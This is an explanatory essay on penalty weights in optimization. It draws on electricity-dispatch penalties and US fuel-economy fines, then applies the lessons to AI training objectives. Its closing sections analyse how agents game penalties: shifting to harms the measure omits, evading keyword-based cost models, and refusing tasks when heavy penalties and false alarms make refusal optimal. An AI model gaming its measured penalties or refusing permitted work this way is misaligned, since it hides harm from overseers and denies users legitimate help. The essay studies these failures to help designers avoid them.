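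The case is strong evidence that a penalty cannot make an optimizer comply when compliance is impossible, but weaker evidence about the penalty's effect on investment. Dominion proposed the faster schedule within weeks of the first high prices, but nobody established whether it would have done so without those prices.

### Penalties in PJM's prices

Before PJM adopted the rule, its market monitor, Monitoring Analytics, estimated that letting penalties set prices would have added $13.5 million to customers' payments in 2017. PJM called the effect negligible, but it has since become much larger. Monitoring Analytics (2026) found that penalties accounted for $14.75 per megawatt-hour of the real-time price in the first half of 2026, up from $5.32 a year earlier. MyChesCo's *PJM Power Costs Jump 50% as Data Centers Drive Capacity Surge* reports an average price of $72.54, so penalties made up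 about a fifth of it. They also accounted for 45 percent of the price increase over the year, more than fuel did.

Some of these penalties come from safety margins. PJM sometimes gives the program a lower limit than a line's actual rating, and the program then applies the full penalty when flow exceeds that limit. Monitoring Analytics judged that PJM applied the penalty incorrectly about 94 percent of the time in such cases, and recommended that PJM stop reducing the limits unless it had much better analysis. A safety margin can keep the actual flow within the line's rating, but under PJM's rules it can also raise prices when the line is not overloaded.

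### Day-ahead weights that were too high

PJM has also found that a weight can be too high for the program to work well. On 27 January 2026, PJM (2026) announced that it was lowering the day-ahead weight for six constraints from $30,000 to $2,000 because the constraints made it hard to reach valid solutions.

PJM did not explain how the high weight caused the difficulty, but a higher weight makes the program willing to shift much more generation to reduce the flow on a line. Suppose that replacing one megawatt of cheap power with expensive power costs $250. At a weight of $2,000, the program will shift up to 8 megawatts to reduce the flow by one megawatt. At $30,000, it will shift up to 120 megawatts, which may overload other lines.

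The lower weight reduces the pressure to make such shifts, but it also causes the program to allow an overload whenever relieving it costs more than $2,000 per megawatt. PJM had made the same change for other constraints in eight earlier notices, beginning in November 2022, and set no end date for any of them.

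## Observation of car makers under fuel-economy fines

Until July 2025, a car maker whose new vehicles fell short of the fuel-economy standard owed the US government a fine in proportion to the shortfall. Like the penalties in dispatch software, the fine was a hinge penalty with a published weight. But the optimizers were companies, which could redesign their products and may have cared about more than the fine.

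### The standard and the fine

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets a minimum for each company's corporate average fuel economy (CAFE), the average miles per gallon of the new vehicles it sells in a model year. Cars and light trucks have separate minimums, and a violation is the shortfall below the minimum. The average is a harmonic mean, which gives more weight to the vehicles that burn the most fuel. A fleet with equal numbers of 20-mpg and 30-mpg vehicles therefore averages 24 mpg instead of 25.

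NHTSA's *Civil Penalties* (2019) gives the fine, before any credits, as

rate × shortfall in tenths of a mile per gallon × number of vehicles in the fleet.

The fine was originally $5 per vehicle for each tenth of a mile per gallon below the standard, and NHTSA raised it to $5.50 in 1997. At that rate, a company that sold 100,000 cars and averaged one mile per gallon below the standard owed $5.5 million, so the penalty weight was $55 per vehicle per mile per gallon. Consumer prices roughly tripled between 1975, when Congress created the fine, and 1997, so the fine lost more than half its value relative to what companies earned from a car. Australia's grid penalties avoid this problem because they are multiples of the market price cap.

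A company that beat the standard earned credits, which it could use to cover a shortfall in the next three years. It could also fall short first and make up the difference within three years. Until model year 2011 it could not sell credits to other companies, so a company that beat the standard every year gained nothing from its surplus. Trading made the surplus worth money, and the penalty became more like a Lagrangian, which rewards an agent for staying inside the limit.

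### Companies that complied and companies that paid

Jacobsen (2012), in *Evaluating U.S. Fuel Economy Standards*, sorted car makers by how far they were from the standard. The table gives some of his figures for cars from 1990 to 2001, when the standard was 27.5 mpg.

| Company | Average distance from the standard (mpg) | Share of years below it |
|---|---|---|
| Honda | +3.96 | 0% |
| Toyota | +2.46 | 0% |
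| Chrysler | +0.19 | 25% |
| GM | +0.08 | 42% |
| Ford | +0.02 | 33% |
| Volvo | −1.84 | 100% |
| BMW | −2.48 | 100% |
| Mercedes | −3.30 | 100% |
| Porsche | −4.10 | 100% |

The standard was not binding for Honda and Toyota. Ford, GM and Chrysler met it almost exactly, using credits from years above the standard to cover years below it, much as an optimizer stops at the corner of a hinge penalty when the weight is above the threshold. Their prices also suggest that the standard constrained them. In years when Ford had a spare credit of one mile per gallon, it charged 4.6 percent more for compact cars and about 6 percent less for full-size ones, which shifted its sales toward larger cars.

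NHTSA's *Summary of CAFE Fines Collected* (2012) lists $818.7 million in fines, nearly all for model years 1983 to 2010. BMW, Mercedes, Porsche and Volvo appear repeatedly. Ford never appears, and GM appears only in a note about a refund. At the $5 rate, BMW's average shortfall would have cost it about $124 per car, which is little compared with the price of a BMW.

If a company pays the fine, giving up the last mile per gallon must have been worth at least the fine to it. BMW paid, so its threshold was at least $50 or $55, and the fine was too low to make it comply. Ford complied, so its threshold must have been below everything it stood to lose from a violation. That may have included more than the fine, so Ford's compliance doesn't show that its threshold was below the fine alone.

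A stricter standard, like a safety margin, doesn't make up for a penalty weight that is too low. When Jacobsen simulated raising the standard by one mile per gallon, Ford, GM and Chrysler each improved by one mile per gallon, but the average for European makers' cars fell by 0.10 miles per gallon. The fine per mile per gallon had not changed, and European makers gained customers who wanted the large cars that the US companies had stopped selling.

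### A loophole with a known cost

Fine records don't show what compliance cost the companies that never paid fines. Anderson and Sallee (2011), in *Using Loopholes to Reveal the Marginal Cost of Regulation*, found a way to measure that cost. The rules favored flexible-fuel vehicles, which can run on gasoline or a gasoline-ethanol blend, by rating them as far more efficient than they were. Outsiders can observe what it costs to add this capability to a car.

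Suppose the equipment costs $100 per car and makes a 25-mpg car count as a 40-mpg car. A company with a fleet of 100,000 cars, all rated at 25 mpg, can raise its rated average to 26 mpg by fitting the equipment to about 10,300 of them. This costs $1.03 million, or about $10 for each car in the fleet, whereas the fine for a 1-mpg shortfall is $55 per car.

The company could also sell smaller cars or install better engines. It will improve engines as long as the next small gain costs less that way than through the loophole, and otherwise it will fit more flexible-fuel equipment. When profit is highest, both methods cost the same at the margin. The observable marginal cost of the loophole therefore equals the company's shadow price, even though outsiders don't know what its other options cost.

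This reasoning fails for a company that has reached the cap on the flexible-fuel bonus. Such a company can gain nothing more from the loophole, so its shadow price may be higher than the loophole's cost. Anderson and Sallee report that the major US car makers met the necessary conditions in the years they studied.

Anderson and Sallee estimated that tightening the standard by one mile per gallon would have cost car makers $9 to $27 per vehicle. An earlier version of the paper, Anderson and Sallee (2009), gave $8 to $28, and the abstract for a seminar that April gave $8 to $18, according to the blog post *The cost of CAFE standards* (2009). The fine at the time was $55 per vehicle for each mile per gallon, about twice the highest of these estimates. If these estimates are right, the fine alone was enough to make these companies comply.

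The blog's author calculated that even $20 per car would be only about 13 cents per gallon of gasoline saved. A reader objected that flexible-fuel cars save no gasoline and that real savings cost much more. For a small change in the standard, the estimate also covers real improvements, because the company equates their cost with that of flexible-fuel cars. The objection is stronger for a large change, because companies would reach the cap on the bonus and have to rely on engines and smaller cars, where each further mile per gallon costs more than the last.

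Companies under a binding constraint look for the cheapest way to satisfy its measure, and here that partly meant improving the rating without improving the car. A higher fine would not have changed this, since the companies already met the standard as NHTSA measured it. Reynaert and Sallee, in *Corrective Policy and Goodhart's Law*, found that gaming of fuel-consumption ratings increased sharply after aggressive policy reforms. But by Anderson and Sallee's reasoning, companies still made every real improvement that cost less than the loophole.

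### Estimates above the fine

Jacobsen estimated much higher shadow prices for Ford, GM and Chrysler, using data from 1997 to 2001. A company can raise its average fuel economy by charging more for vehicles with low fuel economy and less for efficient ones. Jacobsen estimated the markup that demand alone would justify on each vehicle, then measured how the rest of the markup varied with fuel economy. He could not observe manufacturers' markups, so he inferred them from dealers' markups. As a check, he applied the method to companies that the standard did not constrain and found no clear effect.

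The table gives his estimates of the profit each company would lose per vehicle if the standard rose by one mile per gallon.

| Company | Cars | Light trucks |
|---|---|---|
| Ford | $52 | $251 |
| Chrysler | $373 | $157 |
| GM | $438 | $264 |

Five of the six figures are far above the fine. The figure for Ford's cars is close to it, but its standard error is almost as large as the estimate, so the true value could be near zero.

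Fuel prices explain part of the difference from Anderson and Sallee's results. Gasoline cost $1.45 a gallon in Jacobsen's data, so buyers had less reason to want efficient cars. When he simulated a price of $3.50, Ford's cars and GM's trucks were no longer constrained, and the other shadow prices fell by more than half. Kellogg's *Gasoline Price Uncertainty and the Design of Fuel Economy Standards* (2017) also treats changes in fuel prices as shocks to the marginal cost of complying. So the threshold weight moved with the price of gasoline, while the fine stayed the same.

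Fuel prices may not explain the whole difference. A company with a shadow price of $438 should use a loophole that costs $27 until it reaches the cap. Either GM had reached the cap in the late 1990s, or the loophole cost more then, or at least one of the two methods is inaccurate.

### Other reasons to comply

If Jacobsen's estimates are right, the fine was too low to explain why GM complied. He assumes that a violation also has a fixed cost, including legal liability, damage to the company's image and lost political goodwill. A fixed cost can make up for a low penalty weight. In the worked example, an agent facing a hinge weight of 2 gets 33 by violating the limit and 32 by complying, so adding a fixed cost of more than 1 would keep it at the limit.

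If violating the standard carries a fixed cost, a company should either comply or fall well short, because a tiny violation incurs the whole cost for little gain. Jacobsen's figures for cars fit this prediction, since every company that missed the standard averaged at least 1.84 mpg below it. Volkswagen's light trucks do not fit, since they averaged only 0.07 mpg below their standard. Volkswagen paid fines of between $173,000 and $276,000 on them for several model years around 2000.

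Jacobsen does not measure the fixed cost of violation directly. He assumes that it was large enough to justify compliance for the companies that complied and small enough to justify violation for those that paid fines. The companies that paid sold mainly expensive or fast cars, so raising their average fuel economy would probably have cost them more. Most were also European, and Jacobsen suggests that foreign companies may have had less exposure to US environmental lawsuits and less need for political goodwill. Knowing which companies paid is therefore not enough to distinguish a high cost of compliance from a low fixed cost of violation.

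The merger of Mercedes's parent company with Chrysler offers a partial test of whether car makers comply to protect their reputations. The combined company, DaimlerChrysler, incurred fines on its imported cars for model years 2004 to 2007. The 2006 fine, $30.3 million, was still the largest for a single fleet as of 2019. NHTSA lists no fines on DaimlerChrysler's other fleets for those years. If paying any fine at all damages a company's reputation, DaimlerChrysler had already suffered that damage and had little more to lose by letting its other fleets fall short. Those fleets may have complied because their shadow prices were below the fine by then, as Anderson and Sallee's estimates suggest, or because the company wanted to protect Chrysler's name separately from Mercedes's.

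### Changes to the fine

GM did eventually pay fines. Motor1's *GM, Stellantis Fined $363M For Failing To Meet US Fuel Economy Standards* reports that GM had never needed to pay before. (Stellantis is Chrysler's current parent company.) A spokesperson said the company paid fines and used credits from other manufacturers to comply with increasingly strict standards. A stricter standard usually raises the shadow price, so the same fine and concern for reputation may no longer have been enough to make GM meet the standard.

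The size of the fine was uncertain for years. In 2016, NHTSA decided to raise the rate to $14 per tenth of a mile per gallon from model year 2019. According to Harvard EELP's *Corporate Average Fuel Economy Penalties* (2025), the agency reversed the increase in 2019, lost in court in 2020, tried to delay the increase in January 2021, and restored it in April 2022, again starting with model year 2019. A company can respond only to the fine it expects, and by April 2022 the 2019 models had already been designed and sold. TTNews' *Stellantis Forks Out $190 Million in US Fuel Economy Fines* reports that Stellantis paid $112 million for that model year and $78 million for the next. These payments are therefore weak evidence of how a company would respond to a $14 rate it knew in advance.

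By 2024 the fine for each vehicle was $17 per tenth of a mile per gallon, or $170 per mile per gallon, according to the law firm Sidley's *Congress Eliminates Corporate Average Fuel Economy (CAFE) Penalties*. Companies paid more than $1.1 billion in fines for model years 2011 to 2020, but they covered most of their shortfalls with credits. A company has no reason to pay more for a credit than the fine it would avoid, so the fine caps the price. The price of a credit would directly measure the buyer's shadow price, but companies negotiate credit prices privately and don't report them to NHTSA.

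On July 4, 2025, Congress cut the fine rate to zero for all model years for which a company had not yet received a penalty notice, but left the standards in force. A company that cared only about the fine would now ignore the standards, so continued compliance would be evidence that other motives matter. Sidley notes that public companies often have policies requiring them to obey the law, and that a future Congress could restore the fines.

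Other changes soon made that evidence harder to interpret. The same act ended tax credits for buyers of electric vehicles, which also affects what companies sell. In September 2026, NHTSA's *The Safer Affordable Fuel-Efficient (SAFE) Vehicles Rule III* (2026) changed the standards for model years 2022 to 2031. Regulators expect an average of 34.9 mpg by 2031 under the new rules, down from an earlier projection of 50.4, according to CBS News' *Trump administration rolls back Biden-era fuel economy standards* (2026). A company may therefore meet the new standard simply because it is easy to meet. Car makers also plan their models years ahead, so most vehicles on sale in 2026 reflect decisions made before the fine disappeared.

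So far, the evidence on product plans is mostly forecasts. Experts cited in Law360's *NHTSA Fuel Economy Regs Overhaul Crushes EV Ambitions* expect the industry to lose momentum toward electric and other alternative vehicles, although they say the new standards seem inconsequential without penalties. O'Neill (2026) reports in *GM Could Be The Biggest Winner Of US Emissions Rules Rollback* that the lower standard should save GM $20.4 billion through 2031. GM could save that much only if it would otherwise have spent the money to meet the old standard, even though it faced no fine for missing it.

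## Choosing a penalty weight for an AI objective

The fuel-economy fine worked as a price for BMW and more like a limit for Ford. Anyone setting a penalty weight for an AI system has to decide whether the system may trade violations against its other goals or should treat the constraint as a limit, because each choice requires a different calculation of the weight.

### Pricing a harm or prohibiting it

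If a penalty is meant to trade harm against reward rather than act as a hard limit, its weight should equal the damage done by one more unit of harm. Suppose each unit of harm in the worked example does damage worth 2 units of reward. With a linear penalty of 2 per unit, the agent stops at x = 5, where a reward of 35 minus damage of 10 gives 25, the best possible result. An agent with no penalty goes to 6 and an agent with a hard limit stops at 4, and each gets a result of 24. To set this weight, the designer needs to know the damage but not the reward.

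To act as a prohibition, a penalty needs a weight above the threshold, and the threshold depends on the reward. Suppose the activity does no damage up to x = 4, but beyond that a tank overflows and ruins equipment worth 1,000. A hinge penalty with a weight of 5 prevents the overflow, even though 5 is much smaller than the damage.

A weight low enough that the agent will sometimes incur the penalty suits harms that the designer would accept for enough reward, such as electricity use or wear on a machine. The government received BMW's fines, but a penalty in an AI objective compensates nobody and only changes what the agent chooses. A weight high enough to act as a prohibition suits harms that the designer can specify and would not accept for any reward the agent is likely to earn. Krakovna and colleagues make a similar distinction, writing that constraints work well when the designer knows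 exactly what the agent must avoid, but are too inflexible as a general rule against side effects.

A weight below the threshold lets the agent trade harm for reward, so it also relies on the reward measure being accurate. If the measure exaggerates the value of the activity, the agent does more harm. A higher weight keeps the agent at the limit despite the exaggeration, as long as it still exceeds the threshold under the exaggerated reward. A designer who distrusts the reward measure therefore has a reason to prohibit even a harm that would be acceptable in moderation.

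### Units and rescaling

The threshold rises in proportion to the reward, so multiplying the reward in the worked example by ten raises it from 4 to 40. This can happen without anyone changing the objective on purpose. Training programs often divide rewards by their recent standard deviation to keep learning stable. If the standard deviation is 0.5, the reward doubles and the threshold becomes 8, so a weight of 6 is too low. If the standard deviation later grows to 2, the threshold falls to 2 and the same weight is three times what the designer needs. When the program rescales the measured harm as well, the threshold is

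4 × (standard deviation of harm) / (standard deviation of reward).

One remedy is to subtract the penalty from the reward before rescaling, which keeps the ratio between the two fixed. But some programs also clip the result to a fixed range, which can cap the penalty.

Weights from published experiments need the same care. Liebeskind, Bhend and colleagues (2026), in *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning*, tested weights for a simulated heat pump that has to keep a house in Brussels at a comfortable temperature. They divided daily energy use by 0.5 kilowatt-hours per square meter so that energy and discomfort would be about the same size. If they had divided by 0.05 instead, they would have needed a weight of 20 to produce the same behavior as a weight of 2. They conclude that a single reported weight is informative only if readers also know the range over which the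 weight affects behavior.

### More capable optimizers

A more capable agent may find new ways to gain from a violation, which raises the threshold, or better ways to comply, which can lower it. The table shows both effects in the worked example, where the weight is 6.

| New options the agent finds | Best reward within the limit | Threshold | Result at w = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32 | 4 | Complies |
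| A violation of 2 that earns 50 | 32 | 9 | Violates |
| A compliant option that earns 40 | 40 | 0 | Complies |
| Both | 40 | 5 | Complies |

A test of the first agent would show that a weight of 6 works for that agent, but not whether it works for the second. The designer also cannot assume that the two effects will cancel out. An agent that gets better at the task will probably find better compliant options, while one that gets better at finding shortcuts may mostly find violations.

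The way an optimizer searches can also change the effect of a weight. Liebeskind and colleagues compared two learning algorithms, SAC and DDPG, with model predictive control (MPC). An MPC controller uses a model of the building to plan the next 24 hours, carries out the first step of the plan, and plans again. At a weight of 0.07, the MPC controller left the heating off, while both learning algorithms heated the house. The MPC controller's plans did not account for anything beyond 24 hours, so they may have undervalued heat that would still be useful the next day.

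Some bounds on the threshold still hold for a stronger agent. *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection* (2026) applies the bound from one compliant option to agents that can choose at random among policies whose average rewards are between 0 and 1. If one known policy has an average cost δ below the limit, the multiplier is at most 1/δ. This bound doesn't depend on the agent's capability, and it still holds when the agent discovers new policies, provided that the known policy remains available and no policy's average reward can exceed 1.

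However, the limit applies to average harm, so the agent with three plans could do nothing half the time and follow the aggressive plan the other half. Its average harm would be exactly 4 and its average reward 20, twice what the modest plan earns. Any weight above 5 would enforce the average limit, but half of the agent's runs would do 8 units of harm.

The bound also covers mixtures of policies that a particular neural network may not be able to represent. *Beyond Distribution Matching* (2026), which applies exact penalties to fine-tuning, handles this by assuming that there are multipliers for which no setting of the network scores better under the Lagrangian than the constrained optimum. Nobody can check this assumption for a large network by trying every setting.

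### One weight for every situation

The threshold also varies between situations. Suppose the reward in the worked example is ax − x², where a is usually 12 but is 20 once in a thousand runs. The marginal reward at the limit is a − 8, so the threshold is usually 4 but occasionally 12. With a weight of 6, the agent complies in 999 runs and goes to x = 7 in the other. Tests on ordinary situations would probably miss this, because the weight fails only where a violation increases the reward unusually fast.

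Control engineers faced this problem early, because a model predictive controller solves a new optimization problem at every step. Kerrigan and Maciejowski (2000), in *Soft Constraints and Exact Penalty Functions in Model Predictive Control*, proposed choosing one weight large enough for every situation in which the constraints can be met. Falsone, Bianchi and Prandini (2023), in *Dealing with infeasibility in multi-parametric programming*, explain that the procedure must list every combination of constraints that could bind at once, and that even its inventors considered it computationally intensive.

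The number of combinations grows quickly with the number of constraints. In an example from Falsone and colleagues, a controller pushes an object with a force of at most 1 and should keep the object's speed at or below 1. Planning three steps ahead creates 12 constraints, and up to 299 combinations of them could bind. Planning ten steps ahead would create 40 constraints and up to 1.2 billion combinations.

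Falsone and colleagues avoid choosing a weight by treating it as another input. They compute the best action for every situation and every weight, then keep only the parts of the solution that hold however large the weight becomes. The resulting controller first minimizes the total violation, then minimizes cost among the remaining options. When the object started at a speed of 4.5, no plan could meet the speed limit during the first three steps, so the controller kept the violation to a minimum and complied from the fourth step on. In the three-step example, the method has to handle 924 times as many regions as the original problem in the worst case.

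Both methods need an accurate model and a problem with simple, known constraints. The designer of a general AI agent can't list every situation the agent will face, but can realistically either use a bound based on the range of rewards or search for the situations where a violation would gain the most and set the weight high enough for those.

### The cost of a very large weight

When the threshold is unknown and varies, a very large weight, such as a million, will exceed it in more situations and for more capable agents. It also leaves less room for violations when the search is imperfect. The extra weight has no downside if the optimizer is exact, the meter is accurate and the limit can be met, but real systems rarely meet all three conditions.

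When the weight is large, false alarms can make refusing the task the agent's best choice. Suppose the agent in the worked example stays at the limit, but the meter wrongly records a violation of 1 in 1 percent of runs. The average penalty is then 0.01w. At a weight of 100, this is 1, well below the reward of 32. Above a weight of 3,200, the average penalty exceeds the reward, so the agent does best by refusing. If the meter is wrong in 10 percent of runs, the threshold falls to 320.

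Refusing doesn't always avoid the penalty either. Pandit and colleagues gave the Safe RLHF cost model a response that declined to help someone obtain sensitive information from government databases and told the user that social engineering was dangerous and unethical. The cost model scored the refusal as unsafe, apparently because of words like these. A language model trained with a heavy penalty on such scores would learn to avoid those words, even in a refusal.

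Large weights also distort trade-offs with other costs. Liebeskind and colleagues measured discomfort in kelvin-hours, where one kelvin-hour is an hour spent one degree outside the comfort range. For weights between 0.05 and 0.4, the controllers used less than 0.6 kilowatt-hours of electricity to avoid one kelvin-hour in a house of 192 square meters. Replacing a weight of 2 with a hard constraint took about 13 kilowatt-hours for each kelvin-hour avoided with the MPC controller and about 25 with SAC, which few residents would choose to pay for.

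The table shows the averages over three two-week test periods.

| Controller | Weight | Energy (kWh/m²) | Discomfort (kelvin-hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPC | 2 | 2.16 | 6.5 |
| MPC | 1,000 | 2.30 | 4.3 |
| SAC | 2 | 2.11 | 13.1 |
| SAC | 100 | 3.10 | 3.8 |
| SAC with dual update | Rises to 100 | 2.81 | 7.5 |
| DDPG | 2 | 2.13 | 14.3 |
| DDPG | 100 | 2.83 | 5.2 |
| DDPG with dual update | Rises to 100 | 2.76 | 12.7 |

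Excess weight did the MPC controller almost no harm, as the theory predicts. Its energy use changed by only 0.7 percent between weights of 100 and 1,000. The learners were affected much more. Raising the weight from 2 to 100 increased SAC's energy use by 47 percent. SAC then used 35 percent more energy than the MPC controller at a weight of 1,000, with only slightly less discomfort. The learners also had less information about the house, which may explain part of the gap.

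When no option meets the limit, a large weight can also slow down the computation because the solver may need more iterations (*Artificial-reference tracking MPC with probabilistically validated performance on industrial embedded systems*, 2025). This matters for a small industrial computer that must finish before the next control step.

A reasonable compromise is to estimate the threshold in the situations the designer can find where the agent would gain most from a violation, set the weight a few times higher, and then double it as a test. If violations fall when the weight doubles, the first weight was probably too low. If violations stay the same but the agent earns less or refuses more tasks, the weight is probably higher than it needs to be.

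### Fixed weights, dual updates and filters

A designer can also let a dual update find the weight, or avoid weights by using a filter. Before the agent chooses, the filter removes every option that would break the limit.

| Method | What the designer must supply | If all rewards rise tenfold | If no option complies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed hinge weight | A weight above the threshold | The weight may become too low | The agent chooses some violation |
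| Dual update | A limit and an update speed | The multiplier adjusts after a period of violations | The multiplier rises without end or reaches its cap |
| Filter | A test that recognizes violations in advance | Nothing changes | The agent needs a fallback |

A dual update can correct for changes in scale or capability, but only during training, so it can't respond if the agent later meets a new incentive to violate the constraint. The multiplier can also fail to converge. In the heat-pump experiments, a test could start with the house already outside the comfort range, which made some discomfort unavoidable. Since the limit was zero and discomfort cannot be negative, the multiplier could only rise, and it reached its cap of 100 in every run. The final weight was therefore just the cap that Liebeskind and colleagues had picked. Learners trained at a fixed weight of 100 had roughly half as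 much discomfort, perhaps because the dual update spent much of training at lower weights.

A filter has an advantage when the agent's rewards or abilities may change, because no gain is large enough to bring back an option that the filter has removed. Occasional false alarms also do less harm with a filter. If it wrongly blocks the activity in 1 percent of runs, the agent in the worked example earns 31.68 on average instead of 32. With a penalty weight of 10,000 and the same error rate, the agent would refuse every time.

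However, a filter has to detect a violation before it happens. If it checks one action at a time, it may approve a series of actions that are each harmless on their own but together leave no safe action. For example, a filter that checks only whether a car will hit a wall in the next second may let the car accelerate until the brakes can no longer stop it in time. An agent that searches many options will also tend to find harmful ones that the filter mistakenly allows, just as it tends to find options whose harm the meter underestimates.

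MPC designers often combine the two approaches. Falsone and colleagues use hard constraints for what the controller sets directly, such as the force it applies, and penalties for the results, such as the object's speed. A controller can always choose a permitted force, but it may start in a state where no permitted force brings the speed within the limit. For an AI agent, the same division would mean blocking certain tools or commands outright and penalizing harmful results that nobody can predict with certainty. A dual update fits best in a simulator, where violations during training do no damage and a limit on the average is enough.

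### Rankings and finite weights

Some designers want a strict ranking, in which the agent compares violations first and considers reward only to break ties, so no amount of reward justifies any violation. A finite weight does not guarantee this ranking in general. At a weight of 1,000, for example, a reward gain of 1,001 outweighs one unit of violation.

Penalty weights can reproduce a strict priority order if rewards are bounded and violations have a minimum size. If the total reward lies between 0 and 100, a weight of 101 per breach makes breaking a minor rule worse than losing all the reward. If the agent can break that rule up to ten times, a major rule needs a weight above 100 + 10 × 101 = 1,110 to outrank both the reward and the minor rule. If the agent can also break the major rule ten times, a third rule above it needs a weight of more than 12,220. Each new level multiplies the weight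 by about 11, so the sixth needs about 16 million. At that size, small errors in measuring violations can outweigh everything at the lower levels.

Uncertainty causes a deeper problem. At a weight of 101, the agent would never accept a breach of the minor rule that was certain to happen. But for a gain of 50 it would accept any risk of a breach below 49.5 percent, because the average penalty would be less than 50. A strict ranking has the opposite fault, because the agent would reject an enormous gain to avoid a one-in-a-billion increase in the risk of a breach, so reward would almost never influence its choice.

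The designer must therefore decide how much risk to tolerate. To rule out risks above 1 percent whatever the reward, the weight has to be at least 100/0.01 = 10,000. At that weight, a meter that raises false alarms in 1 percent of runs also cancels the largest possible reward, so false alarms must be rarer than the risks the designer wants to exclude.

AI developers have published rules that contain absolute or ranked limits. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* assigns an authority level to each policy and instruction. Users and developers cannot override the hard rules, which are mostly prohibitions. A hard rule takes priority over a user's request for help making a bomb, but a request for a roast generally takes priority over a lower-level policy against abuse.

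Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, a draft from September 2026, ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. A model must fail a task rather than work around the rules, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). Revell's *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (2026) reports that the 37-page draft is meant to guide model development from 2027.

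A written ranking doesn't determine the weight in training. If a developer uses reinforcement learning to teach such a rule, each breach lowers the score by a finite amount, so the trained model may risk breaking the rule when the rest of the score is high enough. The usual penalty on drifting from the original model also leaves every answer possible at any finite weight, even if its probability is tiny. A developer who wants a rule to be absolute therefore needs something outside the objective as well, such as a filter on the model's answers or limits on the tools it can use.

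### Harms that the measure omits

Every method here acts on the measured violation. A harm that the measure omits has a weight of zero, whatever weight the designer chose for the rest. Raising that weight can increase the omitted harm, because it gives the agent more reason to switch from measured harm to unmeasured harm.

A penalty formula can look complete and still miss some kinds of damage. Krakovna and colleagues compare each action with doing nothing at that step, and they show that the simplest version of this measure misses delayed effects. If an agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt, the vase is still intact when the program makes the comparison. When the vase later falls off the end and breaks, the program treats the breakage as something that would have happened anyway, so the agent receives no penalty. They fix this by simulating what would happen later if the agent did nothing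 more, both with and without the action. An earlier method by Turner and colleagues made a similar comparison at a single later moment, so it missed any damage after that.

A cost model for language can have gaps of the same kind. Pandit and colleagues argue that a cost model that reacts to keywords will miss harmful answers that avoid those words. A heavier penalty strengthens a language model's incentive to find such answers, and its measured violation may be zero throughout.

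Designers therefore need a separate check on the true harm, such as human inspection of a sample of the agent's work, that is not used in the penalty. It helps to run this check at several weights. If the inspectors find more harm at higher weights while the measured violation falls, the agent is probably shifting to harm that the penalty doesn't measure, and the designer should fix the measure before raising the weight again.
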